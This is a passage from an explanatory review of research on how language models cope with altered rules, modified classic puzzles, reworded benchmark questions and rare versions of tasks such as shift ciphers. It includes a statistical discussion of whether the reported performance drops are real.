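| Qwen2.5 72B, swapped operators | 20.0 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, letters | 23.1 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, swapped operators | 19.1 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, letters | 28.4 | 57.8 | 72.4 | 77.3 |

The best explanation for the models' difficulty with swapped operators is that the learned meaning of "+" interferes with the new one. With letters as operators, the 72B model rose by 55 points to 99.6% with 512 examples. The 7B model learned most of the letters, but with swapped operators it never scored above the 20% it would get by applying ordinary arithmetic. If the difficulty came from new notation, letters should have been at least as hard as swapped operators, since models rarely see "A" used as an operator.

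The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because swapping operators can also make the calculation harder. It can turn an easy sum into a long multiplication, for example, while 5 A 4 is still an easy sum if A stands for "+". That could explain some errors but hardly a gap of 55 points. The letters also make it obvious that the model has something to work out, whereas a familiar plus sign doesn't, which may be part of how the interference happens. O'Brien and colleagues report the comparison only for Qwen2.5 models that had to infer the rule, so it doesn't show how much the same problem affects GPT-5.

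*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to point the other way. It uses ten number puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students. In each, the solver sees number words from an unfamiliar language and has to work out how they combine, which varies between languages. The expression for 29 means 20 + 9 in French, 30 − 1 in Bengali, and 2 × 12 + 5 in Birom, a language of Nigeria.

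The researchers replaced the number words with letters and varied how the prompt showed the operation. Some prompts left it out ("A B"), while others used the usual symbol ("A + B"), an unfamiliar symbol ("A α B"), or a made-up word. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved the puzzles reliably only when the prompt used the usual symbols.

Here, though, "+" still meant addition, so its learned meaning gave the solver part of the answer, whereas in MatheMagic that meaning was wrong. The two studies suggest that familiar symbols strongly influence a model, which helps or hurts depending on whether they keep their usual meaning. A model also needs enough examples to learn what meaningless symbols stand for. With no examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored only 23.1% with letters.

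Bhattacharya and colleagues built simple puzzles that varied one feature at a time, such as the base or the order of the digits, and both GPT-4 and o1-mini solved them. Neither feature, then, explains why the competition problems were hard. These results are tentative because the study used only ten competition problems.

Models can struggle with unfamiliar symbols even when the prompt defines them. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a small programming language and its formal rules. One condition swapped the meanings of familiar operators, and another replaced the operators with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. Models predicted a program's final values with up to 90% accuracy under the ordinary rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as the rules changed and the programs grew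 more complex.

The rare characters may also have caused trouble because models split each one into several pieces of text. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore chose symbols that models read as single units. They also simplified the task to judging whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. The open coding models they tested still did especially poorly with both swapped operators and new symbols. These programs have many operators whose definitions the model must track, while most MatheMagic questions have only one. New symbols can therefore be hard even when no old meaning interferes.

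### Specialised training and fine-tuning

Further training on mathematics does not necessarily make a model better at mathematics with changed rules. O'Brien and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. With eight examples, the general model scored 29.1% and the maths model 25.3%. With 64 examples, the general model improved to 34.7%, but the maths model did not. The researchers interpret this as a loss of flexibility. The evidence is thin, because the gap at eight examples is not much larger than the variation between test sets, and both versions stayed near 20% at the 1.5B size.

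The researchers also tried to teach the model to find rules by *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. For each rule, Qwen2.5 7B trained on 2,500 prompts with eight examples each. In the most demanding version, it trained on eight rules and was then tested on the ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the ninth rule was to change the sign of the result, but by only 0.4 points for remainders, and it fell by 25.5 points for swapped digits. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others.

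So the training mostly taught particular patterns, and practice on the other rules helped only with the simplest one. However, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and compared it with the version that had. That difference may explain some of the losses.

Fine-tuning works better if the rule stays the same. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, turned two of the 2023 tasks, base-9 arithmetic and the rotated compass, into training material. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.45% on the base-9 problems before training, compared with 91.4% on ordinary ones. The 13.45% does not measure its ability to follow a changed rule, because the prompt never mentioned base 9 and the model could only learn the convention from training.

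In the main method, one copy of the model is given a worked solution and trains a second copy that is given only the question. Gradually updating the first copy to follow the second, instead of keeping it fixed, raised scores on the base-9 problems by 42 points and lowered them on general benchmarks by 0.6 points. The gains were on new problems with the same rule as in training, so they don't conflict with the failure to transfer in MatheMagic.

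Zuin and colleagues also compared training on the learning copy's answers with training on the teaching copy's answers. The teaching copy's answers added a median of 8 more points on the two tasks with changed rules, and little or nothing on ordinary tasks. Their explanation, which resembles interference, is that a model's own answers stay close to what it already tends to write, so it rarely produces text in which the new rule would be useful.

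### Stated rules in the 2026 tests

When a changed rule is simple and stated in the prompt, some models no longer show a gap. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described football penalty shootouts and asked models who had won. In one variant, a team scores by missing the net. Counting misses is no harder than counting hits, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain any drop in accuracy.

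Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, answered all 100 questions correctly under each of the seven sets of rules. So did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had classed as a non-reasoning model. Older models did worse, and Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% under ordinary scoring to 48% when misses counted.

Albright and colleagues also report that solved examples lowered accuracy, by 13 points on average. This looks like the reverse of the MatheMagic result, but the drop may come from how they chose the questions. They drew both the examples and the final question from the half that models had found hardest, while the version without examples used the full range.

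Current models can also adopt new meanings for words. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests translation with supplied word meanings that conflict with what the model has learned. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 used the supplied meaning in more than 99% of trials under four of the five instruction framings. Under the fifth, where the instruction was to ignore that meaning, it always did so with reasoning on, but without reasoning it still used the supplied meaning in 29% of trials. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning on used the supplied meaning in 99.55% of all trials, so it must have used it in nearly all the trials where it was told not to. This is the opposite of a reversion error, because the model applies the new rule even when told to ignore it.

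Longer calculations still cause trouble for smaller models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of up to ten digits and allowing 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems went unsolved. Some of that difference is because multiplication is harder than addition in any base.

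Single attempts can also understate what a model can do. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts. It had a method that sometimes worked, as GPT-4 did in base 8.

Finding an altered rule from a few observations remains very hard even for recent frontier models. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, could recover scientific laws from four measurements. The models gave exactly the right formula 58.6% of the time on average for 20 classic laws, but no model ever did so for altered versions of the same laws.

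Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge of the familiar laws, which keeps models from accepting the altered ones. But a model can recall a classic law from the description of the experiment, while four measurements may not be enough to determine an altered one. The alterations also add terms and make the formulas more complex. For a second set of laws, from papers published after the models' training data ended, success fell from 21.3% on the original laws to 8.9% on the altered ones. The models could not have memorised those originals, so at least some of the drop probably comes from the added complexity.

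### Well-known puzzles with the trick removed

Famous puzzles are useful for testing interference because a model may have memorised the whole answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants that keep the form of the reasoning but change the answer. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. They often gave the solution to the original puzzle, the equivalent of a reversion error. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

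Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested more recent models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% accuracy on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick. Accuracy fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

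To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). The learned meaning of "+" likewise helped with the original task and hurt with the altered one.

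The wording of the riddles may exaggerate the effect. "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, so a model that looks for a trick may be making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be rational, but reply that the model still hasn't checked whether the question requires a trick.

Another way to separate the effects of familiar wording and difficult logic is to retell the altered puzzle in a new setting, much as MatheMagic replaces operators with letters. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes how to do this with a language model, but the procedure keeps a retold puzzle only if the model that wrote it also solves it. This selection would partly explain that model's later success on the retold puzzles.

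Fascendini and colleagues also ran all their models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so their scores don't show what the same models can do when they work through a puzzle first. One problem in *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, gives some indication of this. It alters the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The traveller weighs 60 kg, the wolf and goat 10 kg each, and the cabbage and a new passenger, a dove, 1 kg each. The raft can carry 70 kg, and holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift.

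This variant of the river-crossing puzzle can be solved in three crossings instead of the traditional seven. The traveller takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove across (67 kg after the lift), returns with the dove, and then brings the goat. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, each at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.796 out of 1 with partial credit.

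## New numbers and wording, and how much of the drop survives statistics

The tests so far changed a rule or the logic of a puzzle. A milder test keeps both and changes only a question's names, numbers or phrasing. The same method still gives the answer, so if a model does worse on a new version that is no harder, it has probably memorized something about the original question. This kind of memory is narrower than GPT-4's reliance on base-10 methods in base 9.

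### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems that O'Brien and colleagues also used, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template has conditions to make the answer a whole number, such as requiring certain quantities to divide evenly. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new tests of 100 questions each.

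Of the 25 models tested, mostly small open ones, 22 had lower average scores on the new versions than on the originals. Each prompt included eight solved examples. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, by around 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

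Two further changes had larger effects. Adding two conditions to each question lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 82.1% to 44.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. Adding an irrelevant remark instead lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 63.1%. In one such question, a boy picks kiwis over three days, five of them a bit smaller than average, and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't genuinely reason and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Results from changing only the names and numbers give little support for this in the strongest models. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o1-mini's rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

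### How much variation to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the variation between tests is unsurprising. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart, so Phi-3.5-mini's 15-point gap is within the expected range.

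Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version of it, so there should be almost no variation. This is a reasonable standard when only the names change, but with new numbers a solver can understand the question and still miscalculate.

The same disagreement affects the drop in the average. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and for most models they did. But they treated the original score as exact, though it comes from only 100 answers. For a model near 80%, that score is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and generating more new versions doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Across all the models, they found weak evidence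 of a general drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

### Why 50 versions are not 50 independent observations

In one template, the problem is to find the price of a phone call whose per-minute rate drops after the first ten minutes. A model that applies the lower rate to the whole call will get every version wrong, so testing it on more than a few versions adds almost no information about how well it solves other problems.

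Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test and found that on 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma 2 27B either got the original and all 50 new versions right or got all of them wrong.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If a test has n answers in groups of m, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

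n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 5,000 answers in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 196. An analysis that ignores the grouping will make the results look far more certain than they are.

Długosz and colleagues handled this with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bv + u_t.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_t is the adjustment for template t. The main aim is to estimate b, the effect of a question being a new version. Because of u_t, the regression compares new versions with the original from the same template, so a template that is easy for the language model in every version doesn't count as evidence for or against a drop.

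To measure the uncertainty in b, they refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Each draw of a template included all its versions, so the results show how much the estimate depends on which problems happen to be in the test.

### What remained of the drop

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models. Nineteen scored lower on the new versions, but the change was statistically significant for only eight. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only the result for Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, was still significant.

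The table compares some of the scores, in per cent. The p-value, before the correction, is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the new versions had no effect.

| Model | Originals, 2024 | New versions, 2024 | Originals, rerun | New versions, rerun | p-value, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 |
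| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 0.954 |

Gemma 7B had the largest drop in 2024, 24.4 points, but almost none in the rerun. Llama 3 8B went from a large gain in 2024 to a loss in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the developers updated the model files or that the prompts differed slightly. Copying errors could also be the cause, because the 2024 table gives each of these two models exactly the same score on the new versions as its instruction-following counterpart. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found come from these two models.

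A drop can be real without being statistically significant. The instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points, yet its drop was not significant, so a test with 100 originals can easily miss a real effect of that size. Scores fell for 19 of 20 models, which also suggests a small general drop, though many of the models are closely related and they all answered the same questions. The rerun is stronger evidence against a consistent failure across models than it is for the absence of any drop.

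### Larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers in their questions had not increased significantly, but Długosz and colleagues checked and found that the new numbers were larger. At the cutoff where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points higher in the original questions than in the new ones.

Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed this in one template, about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys in total, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's whole 5.9-point drop in 2024, though one template may not be typical.

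To test the effect across all the questions, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each one. A question containing 20 and 300, for example, gets 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8. When they added this measure to the regression, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models where it had previously been significant.

Larger numbers do not fully explain the drop in all four. For Phi-3.5-mini, accounting for number size raised the odds ratio for a new version from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop, so number size explains a good part of the effect. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result lost significance even though most of the estimated effect remained.

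Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic couldn't explain their results because Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-medium were nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. The rerun supports this for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy did not depend significantly on number size, but their check doesn't generalize to weaker models.

### Different causes in different models

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other kinds of prompt. One reworded the solved examples, and another divided each solution into what the question gives, what to find and how to find it. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. Five of the models showed no statistically significant drop with any of these four prompts.

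Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it answered in ordinary language, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program prompt, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the new versions. Apparently, it could work out the right steps but had trouble calculating the results.

For Gemma 2B, the drop persisted with reworded examples but disappeared when the prompt made the model list the given quantities first. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of which number belongs to which object. The evidence for this is weak because the model solved only 12 of the 100 originals with that prompt.

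Both new prompts in ordinary language lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the originals, from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples and to 16% with the structured ones. The model often returned an empty answer. It may have been unable to follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

Only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a Mistral model for mathematics, seemed to rely on memorised patterns, and Długosz and colleagues inferred this mainly by ruling out other causes. They call all these explanations hypotheses that researchers would need to check by examining the models' internal workings. The study also leaves out OpenAI's models, models with more than 30 billion weights and models newer than the 2024 originals.

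### Irrelevant remarks in newer models

The drop from irrelevant remarks is statistically much stronger. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model, so their objection to the other results doesn't apply here. But the remarks may be misleading. If someone mentions that five kiwis were small, a reader may reasonably think those five shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun of Apple's 2024 study with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions containing irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. The models' scores fell about as much as in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were truly irrelevant and kept 117 of the 945 questions. On those, the drop was at most two points and not distinguishable from zero.

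This version of GPT-4o did well on the remaining questions because of which questions were kept. Better training can't explain the result, since the model dates from 2024. But the filter may have removed the most tempting remarks along with the ambiguous ones, and a second model that judged the same remarks kept three times as many. Some of Apple's questions were also unambiguous. One question was what some school supplies cost now, with a remark that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices.

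### A question about siblings

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided the problem of large numbers by using none above seven. They told each model how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They gave every model four versions with different numbers, running each version at least 30 times with each type of prompt.

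GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Over 60 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and some were never right.

The researchers also kept the description of the family but asked easier questions, such as how many girls there are in total. That answer is also M + 1, but the solver doesn't have to take the brother's point of view. Models that failed the main question mostly did well on these, so neither the arithmetic nor the basic family relations can be the main difficulty.

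*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, described a collapse of reasoning in most of the models available at the time. The 2026 paper adds reasoning models and tests them on less widely known versions of the problem. Reasoning models did much better overall than conventional ones. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, but their scores differed widely between variants that changed only the numbers. o1-preview and o3-mini scored higher and varied only slightly, though Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these models had seen the test questions.

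They suspect the same of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect on the published siblings question but did badly on an unpublished one about Alice and Bob. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after they deliberately trained it on the published question. A leaked question could therefore explain Claude's result, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, and Anthropic released Claude only about a month after the question became public.

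Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not diverse enough. Asking a model the same question many times shows precisely how it handles that question but little about how it handles others. Nezhurina and colleagues also criticise GSM-Symbolic for not showing conclusively that strong models fail, which is a fair criticism of its results with new names and numbers.

### What to ask of a reported gap

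A reader should first check how many different problems a test contains, because a few problems can generate thousands of versions. The uncertainty estimate should reflect differences between problems, as it does when researchers resample whole templates. Separate results for each problem are even more useful, because a model can average 50% by always solving one version and never solving another.

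Researchers should also show that the old and new versions are equally difficult. For word problems, this means comparing the size of the numbers and the number of steps, and checking that each template can generate its original question. Easier control questions help identify the source of the difficulty, but only if they use the same facts as the harder questions. When a test adds irrelevant remarks, researchers should check that the intended answer is still the only reasonable one.

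Finally, the report should identify and count the errors that the proposed explanation predicts. If a model has memorized a question, it should sometimes give the old answer after the numbers have changed, just as a model that keeps using base 10 makes reversion errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

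## How the frequency of a task in training text predicts success

Wu and colleagues could only infer that GPT-4 did better in some number bases because those bases are more common in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted how often versions of several other tasks appear in text.

They argued that because language models are mainly trained to predict the next word of internet text, this training should still affect a model when someone uses it for a different purpose, such as decoding a message. First, a model should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, which is the effect of *task frequency*. Second, it should do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer, which is the effect of *answer probability*. Both predictions are comparative, so they can be true even if a model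 can do the rare tasks.

### Why likely answers have an advantage

If a coded message has only one correct reading, it shouldn't matter how common that reading is in ordinary text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the paper, use Bayes' rule to explain why it matters anyway. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

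P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the coded message. The second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every wrong answer, so the second would have no influence. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so some wrong answers keep a small probability.

Suppose the correct answer is the nonsense word "staz", and the model estimates that "staz" fits the code 50 times better than "stay". If "stay" is 1,000 times more likely to appear in text, the product of fit and likelihood still favours "stay" by 20 to 1.

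When the training text contains fewer examples of a task, a model estimates less accurately which answers fit the input, so its answer depends more on how likely the text is in general. In an extreme case, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### One cipher, two shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and the solver decodes it by counting back 13 places from each letter. With a shift of 12, "stay" becomes "efmk", and the solver counts back 12 places instead. The algorithm is the same, but the second version needs slightly less counting.

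People on internet forums hide spoilers and puzzle answers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which makes a shift of 13 over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded about half of the test sentences with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with a shift of 12, even though the prompt stated the shift and gave an example. It decoded one sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

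GPT-4 did well on only the three most common of the 25 possible shifts: 1 (the simplest example for a tutorial), 3 (which Julius Caesar used), and 13. It scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but only 2% on a shift of 2. The amount of counting can't explain these scores, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3.

The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy in 2023 on this task and four others, all without a chain of thought.

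| Task | Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 13 places | 12 places | about 50 | below 3 |
| Forming an acronym | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word | 76 | 3 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80 | 32 |
| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | (7/5)x + 31 | 33 | 0 |
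| Writing Pig Latin | Ending "-ay" | Made-up ending "-uv" | 39 | 13 |

Some of the rare versions may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Models process text in *tokens*, which are often whole words, so the second letter of a word may be less accessible than the first. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 spell 1,000 words, and it was right 99.9% of the time. This shows that the model has information about how the words are spelled, but not that it can pick out the second letter as easily as the first.

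The sorting result has a better control, which is sorting numbers. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common than reverse alphabetical order in C4, a public collection of web pages, but people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy, so reversing an order does not seem to be hard for it in general.

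The versions of Pig Latin are the most closely matched in difficulty. The game moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", but players disagree about words that start with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". These versions differ by at most one letter, yet GPT-4's accuracy at writing them ranged from 42% for the most common to 23% for a rare one. When it translated back into English, its accuracy did not differ significantly between versions.

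### Likely and unlikely answers

To test the effect of answer probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the sentences. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, and made a third by shuffling the words in the second. One shuffled sentence reads "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones when the shift was 13. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. The largest difference was in swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, where accuracy fell from 83% to 2%.

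The models' errors also fit the explanation. In another test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence before encoding it, so that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. These mistakes resemble reversion errors, except that the model returns to familiar wording instead of a familiar rule.

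The probability of the *input* mattered much less. It had a large effect only when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which they can't work out from the name.

### Separating frequency from difficulty

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the cipher to measure frequency, answer probability and difficulty together. They encoded seven-letter strings with each of the 25 shifts and asked GPT-4 to decode them one letter at a time. Some of the original strings were ordinary words such as "mariner", and others were nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

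A solver can decode a shift of k by moving back k places or forward 26 − k places, so the shortest route takes min(k, 26 − k) steps. A shift of 25 therefore takes one step, and a shift of 13 takes the most. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13, where it should have been lowest if difficulty were the only influence.

Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression of the form

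log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ log P(answer) + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · min(k, 26 − k) + …,

where p is the chance of a correct answer and the remaining terms are the shift k and the probability of the coded text. Answer probability, shift frequency and the number of steps all had highly significant effects. Since the regression estimates them together, each helps to predict accuracy even after accounting for the others.

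Frequency may not explain all of the jump in accuracy at 13. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction. This mistake gives the wrong letter for every shift except 13, where moving forward or back gives the same letter.

Their comparison of GPT-4's written steps with its final answers is harder to explain this way. For 19 of 100 nonsense strings with a shift of 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its steps but still gave the right final answer. With a shift of 4, this happened once. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had a second, memorised way to get from the coded text to the answer for the common shift of 13, which could correct errors in its steps.

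With a shift of 13, GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely word, getting 70% of these right and only 26% of the nonsense strings. Most of its correct answers on the likely words came after steps that contained a mistake, so a preference for likely text can correct errors as well as cause them.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the calculation the same, so its failures with letters did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

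### OpenAI's o1

The extra training that reasoning models receive might remove these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) tested this on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

On the original questions, the gap between common and rare versions nearly disappeared. For acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But scores this close to perfect can't show whether one version is harder for the model than the other, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks more difficult.

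A harder sorting test used lists in which every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. On these lists, it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher test, o1 decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were likely sentences, but did better with 13 when the answers were less likely.

Even without such changes, answer probability had a large effect on o1's accuracy, although reasoning training had greatly improved performance on rare tasks. On the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

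### Thinking tokens as a measure of difficulty

o1 also provided a second measure. OpenAI hid its chain of thought but reported its length in *thinking tokens*. If two students both get full marks but one takes twice as long, the time reveals a difference that the marks can't. In the same way, a model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of tokens it needs can keep growing with difficulty.

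o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions of the acronym and cipher tasks than on the common versions, though its accuracy was almost the same on both. It also tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely. For the other three tasks, it used about the same number of tokens on the common and rare versions.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to treat written steps as part of the computation. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the cipher but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its performance fell to about its level without a chain of thought. Token counts also rise with difficulty in an ordinary model. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote shorter answers on mathematics problems it could solve without written steps.

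A higher token count doesn't show why a task is harder. For example, o1 may spell out each word to find its second letter, which would take extra tokens no matter how common the task was.

The length of a model's output may not track difficulty when problems are unfamiliar. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find routes through mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. The number of steps gives an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the model wrote longer outputs for harder mazes. On other kinds, the relationship disappeared. The model kept writing until it reached its limit on open grids with no walls, which are among the easiest problems. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.02 between output length and difficulty for unfamiliar mazes in the same kind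 of experiment.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning trace reflects a problem's distance from the training data, not its difficulty. If so, token counts could still be used to identify rare tasks, but not tasks that require more work. However, their model learned by copying a search procedure, so the result may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning, such as o1.

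Comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds that models tend to use more tokens on questions that take people longer, even after accounting for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which uses made-up words, finds no such match in general.

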